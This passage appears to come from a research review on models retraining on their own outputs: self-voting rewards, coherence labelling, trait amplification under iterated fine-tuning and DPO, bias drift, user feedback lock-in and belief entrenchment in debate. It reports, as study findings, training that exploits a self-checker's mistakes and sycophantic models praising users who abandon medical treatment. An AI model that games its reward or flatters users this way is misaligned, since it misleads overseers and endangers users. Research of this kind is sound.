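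Wilson and colleagues found that votes closely track the truth, while He and colleagues claim that collapse is inevitable. These results are compatible because they concern different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 26 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues also say that agreement at each step doesn't guarantee that two runs end in the same place.

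Extrapolating the measurements doesn't predict the collapse, either. Over the nine steps measured, the accumulated error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59, and the accumulated true signal grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.76. If both trends continued, the error would shrink relative to the signal and the run would never collapse. A run can collapse only if its separate errors on particular questions give way to a single error that affects every question.

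The failed runs end in such a mistake. When a model answers 0 to every question, its errors all follow one rule, so they no longer cancel, however large the batch. Ding's model, in which a small shared bias grows until it flips answers, describes one way this could happen. To test that explanation on a language model, someone would have to measure how closely the errors align throughout a long run and see whether alignment rises before accuracy falls.

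The two lines of research lead to conflicting advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend new and varied questions, because errors can accumulate when questions are repeated. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on a few questions hundreds of times was safe, but training on large collections was not. Wilson and colleagues also prefer labels from the current model. Labels from the original model were almost as accurate at step 20, but they delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for labels from the current model. In Shafayat and colleagues' longer runs, however, labels from the original model prevented the collapse. A developer may therefore have to choose between faster learning at the start and stability later.

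Errors may also cancel out more often in mathematics than elsewhere, because arithmetic slips in different problems have little in common. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worse on widely held misconceptions, where a model's errors on many questions could have the same source.

### Checking instead of voting

He and colleagues contrast all these rewards with external ones, which come from a procedure such as running a program or checking a formal proof. A compiler's result doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so training can't raise the reward just by making the answers agree.

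Their own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25, for example, a player can reach 46 as 25 + 3 × 7. Checking such an expression is much easier than finding one. The model proposed expressions and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether each was correct, and this judgment was used as the reward.

Two base models reached higher accuracy this way than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dropped as training began to exploit the checker's mistakes. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base version succeeded with only one.

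He and colleagues call this reward external, but the checker was the model itself. The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own checks when checking is much easier than solving, though even then the base model's results depended on the wording of the prompt. The experiment offers only indirect evidence about independent checkers. The comparison also left out majority voting, which had been one of the most stable of the five rewards.

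*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by using a tool to verify answers during majority-vote training. A less popular answer can then win when the most popular one is wrong. The tool adds information that the vote lacks, but only for questions it can check.

### Labels chosen for mutual consistency

Where no tool can check the answers, a developer can still compare the model's answers to different questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this with internal coherence maximization, a method that looks for a set of labels that predict one another well. Suppose the task is to mark 1,000 proposed solutions to maths problems as right or wrong. The version of the method for large datasets works as follows:

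1. The pretrained model labels each solution.
2. A program resolves contradictions by choosing the most probable consistent labels. For instance, two solutions that give different answers to the same problem can't both be right.
3. The program divides the solutions at random into several groups, keeping those that could contradict each other together.
4. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels this one.
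5. The program resolves any new contradictions, trains the model on the combined labels, and begins another round from step 3.

The method tends to keep a label if a model trained on the other labels would predict it. If the model wrongly accepts one solution with a sign error but rejects fifty similar ones, the copy trained on those fifty will probably correct the mistake. The method can therefore change a belief that a majority vote on that question alone would only have strengthened.

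According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), internal coherence maximization and several related methods have matched the results of training on true labels. The paper defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to all the answers together. It proves that self-improvement succeeds if the model's prior approximates the process that generated the data well. This condition resembles the one for majority voting, except that the model has to favor the right combinations of answers rather than the right answer to each question separately.

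Consistent labels can still be wrong. Three popular myths are that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, that sugar makes children hyperactive, and that people use only 10% of their brains. Texts that repeat one myth may well repeat others. Suppose a model gives the first myth a 55% chance of being true, and has an 80% chance of giving each later myth the same label as the one before it. It then labels all three true with probability 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.35 and all three false with probability 0.29, and any mixture is less likely than either. The most coherent set of labels, in the sense of the most probable, is therefore wrong about all three myths.

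The steps that remove isolated mistakes do not help here, because each myth supports the others. Errors shared in this way also fail to cancel in Wilson and colleagues' batches. The labels could also consistently track the wrong property. If tidy solutions are easy to tell from messy ones, labels based on tidiness might predict one another as well as labels based on correctness, and nothing in the method would identify which property the developer wanted.

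A simpler variant, the iterative bootstrap, needs no training. The model first answers every question separately. It then answers each question again with all the other questions and answers in its prompt as examples, and repeats this for several rounds. The answers can be free text, so the method also works on open-ended questions, which have no short list of labels to search through.

If the model's answers in these different contexts fit a single joint distribution, the bootstrap is a form of Gibbs sampling, which visits each combination of answers in proportion to its probability. In the three-myths example, it would call the myths all true 35% of the time, all false 29% of the time, and give mixed labels the rest of the time. Maximising coherence would instead turn the model's slight lean towards "true" into three firm false beliefs. Griffiths and Kalish found a similar difference between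 learners who sample a hypothesis and learners who pick the most probable one.

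## Experiments that retrain models on their own opinions and personas

Opinions and personas can't be checked against an answer key, as maths problems can. Experiments on them therefore measure whether a trait, such as a chatbot's gloominess or a news article's political slant, grows from one generation of training to the next.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of these experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They first gave each model one of seven traits by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

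| Trait | How it shows in the model's replies |
|---|---|
| Bliss | Mystical, effusive language about flames and spirals |
| Misalignment | Harmful advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up |
| Hopelessness | Gloom about the user's plans and the model's own abilities |
| Lucky | Superstitious optimism |
| Sycophancy | Lavish praise, for instance for replacing all one's books with rocks |
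| NVIDIA bear | Distrust of shares in the chip maker NVIDIA |
| Misanthropy | Cynicism about human nature |

The resulting "seed model" produced training data for the next model, and each later model did the same for its successor. GPT-4o-mini graded every generation from 1 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait, based on answers to twelve questions per trait, such as how to relax when feeling overwhelmed. A run counted as amplification if the score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

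Roe and colleagues compared three training methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a chat model to reproduce example replies. In each cycle, the newest model answered questions about work, health and everyday decisions, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on its answers.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** does the same with free-form text. The newest model continued an opening such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and a fresh copy trained on the resulting documents. This imitates what happens when AI-written web pages end up in the training data of later models.
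- **Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, trains on pairs of replies to the same question. It makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Here the newest model wrote the preferred replies and the original model wrote the rejected ones, as if users always liked the latest version better.

### Copying rarely strengthens a trait

Twelve of the 270 document-training runs met the 15-point rule: five for bliss, five for the NVIDIA trait and two for misalignment. Amplification was just as inconsistent in the chat experiments. When a small Qwen model started from 24 "lucky" examples and each generation trained on 30 or 40 replies, the trait grew stronger over the cycles. With 26 starting examples, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth cycle.

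The bliss score stayed roughly level when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 replies, so more data did not produce more growth. With enough starting examples, the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. A trait that lost a tenth of its strength each cycle would be down to 12% of its original strength by then, so copying can preserve a trait almost fully when the sample is large.

Roe and colleagues also reran chat settings that had shown amplification, using new random choices. The trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 reruns when they kept the same seed model, but in only one of 170 when they trained a new seed model from the same recipe. The second figure makes amplification look more fragile than it probably is. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 starting examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more raised it past 80. Because the score rises so steeply,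 many of the new seed models had hardly any hopelessness to pass on. In the reruns that kept the seed model, which are the better guide, results depended heavily on the trait. Hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 standard reruns, and luckiness in none of 20.

### Preference training

By contrast, when each DPO cycle continued from the latest model, bliss and luckiness grew under a wide range of settings and in some runs reached the top of the scale. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded.

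A calculation shows why restarting matters so much. Suppose the original model shows a trait in 10% of its replies and the seed model in 23%, a difference of 1 in log-odds. Suppose each round of training shifts a model by half the log-odds difference between the preferred and rejected replies.

| Round | Continuing from the latest model | Restarting from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 23% | 23% |
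| 1 | 33% | 15% |
| 2 | 51% | 12% |
| 3 | 76% | 11% |

Even small gains in the trait add up when a model continues training from one cycle to the next. A model that restarts each cycle loses those gains, so the trait grows only if a single cycle makes it stronger than it was in the model being learned from. Roe and colleagues found one exception, which fits this account. When the learning rate never declined and each cycle used a large data set, the trait grew despite the restarts, though it stopped growing after the second cycle.

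Restarting from the original model would be a safeguard, but the developer would lose anything useful the latest model had learned since then.

### Loss of coherence

Amplified models often stopped making sense. The "lucky" chat model scored close to the maximum for luckiness with replies made up almost entirely of lucky emojis. A large Qwen model with the misalignment trait eventually produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this incoherence as a natural safeguard, since nobody would deploy such a model or want to train on its output.

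This protection is incomplete, however. Under continued DPO, the grader's coherence scores usually stayed high, and the main symptom was much shorter sentences. The range of plausible next words also widened as the trait grew, so these models were not just repeating one phrase. In the chat experiments, the sycophantic models remained fluent on the surface while praising users who had stopped taking their medication or wanted to replace surgery with essential oils. Real users might also reward sycophancy.

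### What the tests could have missed

The 15-point rule can produce both false positives and false negatives. It uses the highest score from the fourth cycle onwards, so random variation has several chances to push a score over the threshold, and some of the 12 cases may be due to chance. A seed model that already scores above 85 can never qualify. A trait that gained one point per cycle would not qualify in a short run either, although over many generations of models it could matter more than a sudden jump that leaves the model writing emojis.

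Twelve questions and one AI grader can't capture every way a trait might show. For example, the grader scored the NVIDIA trait as general caution because an opinion about a single company seemed too narrow to survive many cycles. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and most runs used at most a few hundred examples per cycle. Training on billions of documents, only some of them AI-written, could have different effects. The experiments also used single questions, whereas users have long conversations with chatbots.

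The experiments mostly tracked exaggerated traits that the researchers had planted. A leaning that a model already has might behave differently, because a fresh copy of the original model also has it.

### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, studied political leaning in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They collected 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. GPT-2 wrote its own version of each article by continuing passages from it. Before any fine-tuning, a classifier rated 46.8% of these versions right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, which leaves about 5% left-leaning.

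They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the real articles and trained ten further generations on synthetic ones. The right-leaning share was 53.7% after fine-tuning on the balanced real articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth synthetic generation. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so almost all of the growth came from a decline in the left-leaning share. In one article about immigration, the model changed "undocumented" immigrants to "illegal" ones from the start, and by the fourth generation the text had turned into praise for Donald Trump's character.

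The rise from 53.7% to 67.6% is 13.9 points. Roe and colleagues measured trait scores rather than a share of articles, but a change of that size would have fallen just short of their threshold. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

Text quality also fell over the generations, and by the tenth the articles were largely incoherent. This makes the later ratings less trustworthy, since the classifier was trained on real journalism. Mixing in 10% real articles in every cycle kept the text readable and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9%. In a second experiment that began with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% with the same mixing. This doesn't show that the remedy failed, because the real articles mixed in were also all centrist, and training on them should make a model more centrist.

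Wang and colleagues argue that growing bias and deteriorating text have separate causes. Of the 9,216 neurons they examined, weight changes in 3,243 tracked the political lean and weight changes in 1,033 tracked text quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. Two groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with the groups being unrelated. It doesn't identify a mechanism for the bias or the deterioration.

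### Does selection drive the growth?

The contrast between copying and DPO suggests that retraining alone is harmless and that traits grow when something selects among a model's outputs. Roe and colleagues varied both the type of training and the starting point, so their experiments can partly test this.

| Training | Each cycle restarts from the original | Each cycle continues from the latest model |
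|---|---|---|
| Copying documents | 12 of 270 runs amplified | No significant growth in the runs tried |
| Preference pairs | Rare | Growth under many settings |

In these runs, reliable growth required both continuing from the latest model and using preference pairs. So selection matters, but its effects also have to accumulate. Hopelessness does not fit this account well, because it grew in some chat runs without preference pairs, about equally often with and without restarts.

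In the GPT-2 experiment, the selection took place during text generation, since nobody ranked the articles. GPT-2 generated them deterministically, which normally means that it always took the most probable next word. A model that would otherwise choose "illegal" over "undocumented" 60% of the time then writes "illegal" every time, and the next model learns from text in which "undocumented" never appears.

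Milder settings can have the same effect more slowly. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words in proportion to their probabilities, and lower temperatures make it pick the more probable words even more often. A temperature of 0.9 multiplies the log-odds between two words by 1/0.9, which turns a 60% preference into 61%. If each generation exactly matched the word frequencies in its predecessor's text and then wrote at 0.9, the preference would reach about 67% after five generations.

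Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used that temperature with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. They trained it on short professional biographies, had it write new ones, and trained it on those, for five rounds. To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. In one set of runs, each round further trained the previous round's model, and the new biographies began with the first 30 tokens of real ones. The accuracy gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five. General knowledge had barely changed after the first round, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed the early rise in bias.

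Other results from the same experiments are less clear. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5, while the model's general knowledge score dropped to the level of random guessing. On a separate test, the share of stereotyped sentences that the model preferred did not rise or fall steadily. Proskurina and colleagues report growing bias in all four set-ups, including those that restarted each round. This is evidence that bias can grow without preference training, but the low temperature may explain some of the growth.

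Ren and colleagues tested their theory of iterated learning with a chain of models that learned only from examples in their prompts. Each model saw which groups of objects had switched on a light, stated a rule for what each object did, and made up new examples for the next model. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Later models in the chain were more confident that the screen was "off", meaning it could not switch on the light. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the models became almost certain of this under five of six versions of the prompt.

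Some chains then received outside feedback from a program that tested each proposed rule against the eight original examples. With this feedback, the final rules from one version of GPT-3.5 correctly predicted an average of 7.4 of the eight examples, up from 5.6. The share of final rules with the screen "off" also rose, from 80% to 100%. The researchers had chosen examples that fitted both a rule with the screen "off" and a rule without it, so the program's test could not eliminate either one. The models' existing bias could then determine which of the passing rules they chose, as in the theory.

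In another of their experiments, models invented acronyms from earlier models' examples and drifted toward acronyms that were common words. When half of the starting examples were common words, that share rose to 96% if each model learned from the previous model's unfiltered acronyms, but stayed at 50% if a filter passed on only the uncommon ones.

A trial with real preference training showed that selecting for one quality can amplify another. Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B in repeated rounds on its own replies, which another model had ranked by helpfulness. The replies became more helpful but also much longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length with little loss of helpfulness, but too strong a preference for brevity made the replies less helpful.

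These experiments support a broader version of the selection hypothesis, in which a trait grows if the training text is, on average, more extreme than the model that produced it. The cause can be a user's preference, a comparison with an older model or a low temperature. Iterated-learning theory also helps to explain why the planted traits usually faded while GPT-2's rightward lean grew. When each model in a chain learns from the previous one's output, the chain drifts toward the prior. The original Qwen and Llama models were not mystical, but GPT-2 already wrote far more right-leaning articles than left-leaning ones. Its lean grew beyond that starting point, as the theory predicts when learners pass on only their most probable output.

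### Why plain retraining does not make a model better

If a model generates text at a temperature of 1 and trains on an unlimited, unfiltered sample of it, it learns nothing, because it already gives each passage the probability with which that passage appears in the sample. A finite sample differs from the model's probabilities only by chance, so training on it teaches the model those random differences.

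Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested plain retraining on OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained further on that text. The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text it was given as an opening. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The losses were small, but scores fell in nearly every round.

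To rule out a fault in the training settings, they repeated one round with a billion tokens of real text instead of the model's own. The larger model stayed at about 65, whereas training on its own text had lowered it to 64.5. The smaller model rose to 60.6 on one collection of real text and to 66.3 on another. The gain to 66.3 is surprisingly large for so little text from a collection the model had already trained on, so it deserves some caution.

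Keeping only the passages that were predictable to the model, only the unpredictable ones or only those in between produced no gain over the original model. The variety of the synthetic text did not explain the results either. GPT-4o judged the real text to be better training material in at least 77% of comparisons, usually by a wider margin in later rounds.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training works, the gains come from the outside intelligence people add by designing the prompts and filters. They inferred this from the failure of plain self-training and did not test any such design. Majority voting improves results on maths problems, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. This only partly fits their conclusion, because people wrote the problems and chose the voting rule but did not supply the answers. On a political question, a vote would select the model's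 most common opinion just as efficiently, but there would be no reason to think that opinion was the best one.

### The loop that runs through users

A chatbot trained on its users' reactions learns from preferences it may already have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop will lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

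In the formal model, an AI adviser and its users estimate an unknown number. The users keep taking noisy measurements. In every round, the AI combines the users' current beliefs and reports the result, which the users combine with their own measurements. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. The AI's report contains the users' own earlier beliefs, but they treat it as independent evidence, so they count the same measurements again.

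Suppose there are N participants, including the AI, and the AI gives a measurement weight λ₁. Each of the N − 1 users then gives it weight λ₁λ₂, and the AI receives it again from all of them, so every round trip multiplies its weight by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both λ₁ and λ₂ at 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, and all the repeats together add only a third to the original weight. With both at 0.2, the multiplier is 4. After five round trips, the repeats of an early measurement carry 1,024 times its original weight, far more than a new measurement does.

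Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimate is certain to reach the truth eventually if the multiplier is 1 or less, and has zero probability of doing so if it is more than 1. Even above 1, the theorem only rules out reaching the exact value, so the estimate could still end up close. If 100 users' first measurements are each typically off by 10, their average is typically off by 1, and the group could settle permanently on an estimate about that close to the truth, though with far too much confidence. The model assumes that users never learn to discount the AI's repetition of their own views, and it leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

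The researchers simulated the loop in ordinary language, with GPT-4.1-Nano playing both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people began with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority summarised everyone's views, and the people updated theirs according to how much they had been told to trust it. GPT-4.1 scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On one, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

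The formal model explains the convergence and the growing confidence, but not why a divided group would settle near one end. The one-sided result may have come from GPT-4.1-Nano, which wrote every opinion and every summary. If it slightly favoured one side, that bias could have moved the group that way over 200 rounds. A simulation with several different models, or with an authority that couldn't see the group's opinions, would help separate the model's bias from the effect of the loop.

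For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. They extracted concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts drawn from it at random tended to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages.

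Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed on the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on exactly those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward all three times. The result was weaker for the most active 1% of users, whom the researchers followed individually. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

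Even a clear bend can't establish the whole loop. A new version may attract different users, or different tasks from the same users. Its style may also change what people type without changing what they believe. The hypothesis requires that the new version absorbed beliefs shaped by earlier versions, and conversation logs contain no information about that. A fall in diversity also doesn't mean that people became more wrong, since diversity also falls when people abandon a myth. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and call the evidence preliminary.

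They suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some users. This could show whether the replies change people's opinions. To test whether people's reactions in turn change the model, a company would also have to train separate versions of it on the two groups' reactions and compare what those versions tell new users.

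## Measurements of how beliefs move during reasoning and debate

A model's beliefs can also move without training, while it reasons through a question or debates a copy of itself. Researchers measure the movement by recording the belief before and after. Anyone planning to train a model on the outcomes of its debates first needs to know which way debate moves its beliefs.

### The Martingale Score

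A rational reasoner can't predict which way its own beliefs will move next. In *Martingale Score*, He and colleagues turned this principle into a test. For each reasoning step, they recorded the belief before the step, b, and the change that followed, Δb. They then fitted a straight line to all the pairs:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, apart from chance, if the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. A positive slope means that beliefs move away from a pivot at −β₀/β₁, the belief at which the line predicts no change. For instance, with a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of −0.05, the pivot is 0.5, so a belief of 0.8 rises to 0.83 on average and a belief of 0.2 falls to 0.17.

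The effect of a small score compounds, because each step multiplies the belief's distance from the pivot by 1 + β₁. GPT-4o scored 0.067 per step on questions about values. If its pivot were 0.5, ten such steps would move a belief from 0.60 to 0.69.

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. They had either no system prompt, an instruction to be critical of their own opinion, or an instruction to argue only for what they already believed. Combining the models, tasks and prompt conditions gave 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step and another 54 in which it debated a copy of itself that took the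 opposing side.

In step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The three negative scores all came from paper review when the model was told to argue only for its existing belief, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. Two were significantly negative, so either the instruction had the opposite effect or the measure did not work as intended there.

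| Domain | Average score, step by step | Average score, debate | Debate scores significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.07 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 0.14 | 11 of 18 |

He et al. pooled results from the three domains and concluded that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages for each domain support this for forecasting and, less clearly, for contested opinions, but debate more than doubled the average entrenchment score in paper review. The highest score, 0.25, came from Llama 4 Maverick when it debated papers with instructions to question its own beliefs.

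The debate scores are also much less precise. A score of −0.093 in a forecasting debate did not differ significantly from zero, while a score of 0.012 in step-by-step forecasting did. Imprecision therefore partly explains the lack of significant entrenchment in forecasting debates, but 12 of the 18 forecasting debate scores were negative, so they don't suggest a hidden positive trend.

The outcomes of the forecasting questions were known by the time of the analysis, and He and colleagues found that greater entrenchment went with worse forecasts. For step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. The association remained after controlling for the model and the prompt. But it comes from comparisons between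 set-ups, and no experiment changed entrenchment while holding everything else constant.

They found no such link in paper review, the domain where debate entrenched beliefs most. They attribute this to noise in conference decisions, which is plausible because committees often disagree about the same paper, but it still leaves no evidence of harm in that domain. Across the experiments, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so entrenchment and a small gain in accuracy can occur together.

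### What a positive score can mean

GPT-4o assigned all the beliefs. After each step, it was told to give its own probability, as an independent observer, that a claim was true. The score therefore measures how a model's text changes GPT-4o's probability. If GPT-4o finds long one-sided arguments persuasive, it will report rising probabilities even if the model that wrote them would have given the same answer throughout. Agreement between GPT-4o and the other raters doesn't rule this out, because they all followed the same instructions.

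Random rating errors bias the slope downward because the starting belief is used both as the predictor and to calculate the change in belief. Suppose GPT-4o rates an opening at 0.65 when 0.60 would be accurate, then correctly rates the next step at 0.60. The belief appears to have fallen from a high start, although it didn't change. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.05, a true slope of 0.10 is measured as about 0.035, and a true slope of zero as about −0.06. This bias would mean that the positive scores understate entrenchment, and that there may have been some entrenchment in the forecasting debates too.

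A different kind of rating error would bias the slope upward. GPT-4o received the whole chain of reasoning at once and rated the belief at every step, with an instruction to consider only the text up to that point. If later text influenced its earlier ratings, an argument that ended in "yes" would get a higher opening rating, and the rise that followed would look predictable. Suppose beliefs have the same spread as before and typically change by 0.1. If each rating included 30% of the change that came next, a true slope of zero would be measured as 0.05, above the average for step-by-step forecasting. Showing GPT-4o one step at a time would remove this risk.

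Even a perfectly measured slope is not exactly the same as entrenchment. If the pivot is at 0.2, a model that leans toward "no" with a belief of 0.4 will tend to drift toward "yes", but the score will still be positive. If every belief rises by 0.05, the change is predictable but the slope is zero. Moving away from 50% also helps a model that starts underconfident, as in the worked example of majority voting.

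### Why both debaters can't be right

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used the debaters' own estimates instead of a rater's. Ten models debated six policy motions in three rounds. After each speech, the debater privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

| Opponent | Average after the opening speech | Average after the final speech |
|---|---|---|
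| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy, with both estimates public | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| An identical copy, with the odds stated as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

One side wins each debate and the other loses, so the two sides' average chance of winning is 50% however well they argue. Models debating an identical copy of themselves estimated their chance of winning at 75.2% on average, so the two sides' estimates added up to about 150%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more by the end.

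An average estimate above 50% over many debates can only be overconfidence, because favorable and unfavorable private information must balance out. In a single debate, both debaters could reasonably be above 50%, like two poker players who each hold a good hand and can't see the other's. These debaters did have a little private information, because each gave its estimate before reading the opponent's speech from the same round. The rise from 64% to 75% during the debate is a separate error, because a debater that could expect it whatever its opponent said should have started at 75% or, better, stayed near 50%.

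Telling the models that they had even odds brought their average opening estimate to about 50%, but individual models still differed. o3-mini answered 50% every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o-mini averaged 57%. The overall average then rose by about six points in the next round and by one more in the last.

These are beliefs about winning, and a debater can overrate its own speeches without becoming surer that its side of the motion is true. People are overconfident in this way too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though the students' estimates varied much more than the models'.

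### Confidence when the debaters want the right answer

Confidence also grows in multi-agent debate, where no agent has a side to defend. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since agents that start out more confident have less room to rise. But agents with wrong answers finished near 90% confidence, only modestly below those with right answers, so a user could hardly have told right answers from wrong ones by stated confidence.

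The evidence on whether debate makes confidence more informative is mixed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with having each model revise its answer alone. On hard general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model that worked alone was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. After debate, the gap was 1.4 points. The Llama and Ministral models also had smaller gaps after debate.

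*More Debate, Same Evidence* found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better in the second round than in the first. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60.6% of the time, up from 53.5%, where chance would give 50%. Second-round confidence was still correlated much more strongly with first-round confidence (0.69) than with correctness (0.10). Answers stated with at least 0.9 confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than those with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

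Debate can correct errors that a model initially made with high confidence. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two reasoning models debate questions about cause and effect. The models became much more confident, especially after one persuaded the other, but debate also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with over 90% confidence. This count includes only successes, so it doesn't measure the net effect of debate.

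### Opinions before and after a debate

Opinion questions have no right answer, so researchers can only measure how much a debate moves a model and test whether the arguments caused the change. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) asked models to rate political and social statements from −10 to 10. Two copies of the model then debated the statement from assigned sides, and a third copy rated it before and after reading the exchange. In debates they call biased, the researchers told the copy defending the model's initial opinion to argue badly.

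They also asked each question 20 times and in different words to measure how much the ratings vary without debate. The table gives the English results for five of the models.

| Model | Spread when asked repeatedly | Shift from rewording | Shift after a fair debate | Shift after a biased debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Large | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
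| Llama, smallest version | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The smallest Llama model moved almost nine points on a 20-point scale whether its own side argued well or badly, so the quality of the arguments can hardly have affected it. Rennard and colleagues interpret large shifts as a sign that a model's opinions are flexible, which is too generous in this case. Mistral Large moved more than twice as far when its own side argued badly, as expected of a reader who follows the arguments. Qwen2's shift was smaller than the ordinary variation in its ratings. The size of a shift also doesn't show whether an opinion became more moderate or more extreme.

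Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran a similar test on newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions with fixed answer options, and for each reply they were told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the other models, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in 92% to 97% of cases, a model finished with the option it had picked at the start.

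In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and a model called Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points but kept its answer.

For two models, Qian could read the probabilities of the answer options. After a model had stated its choice, the probability of that option was already close to 100% and barely changed, even when the other model objected, so this measure could detect little entrenchment or moderation. Support for the reasoning changed more easily. After an objection, a Qwen model's most likely rating of its own earlier argument fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases.

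### Debate against a plain vote

On questions with right and wrong answers, debate improves accuracy only if the agents do better after it than they would by voting on their initial answers. Choi and colleagues compared the two using five agents on seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, logic, two kinds of common sense, and judgments about which of two replies people prefer.

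| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine versions of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

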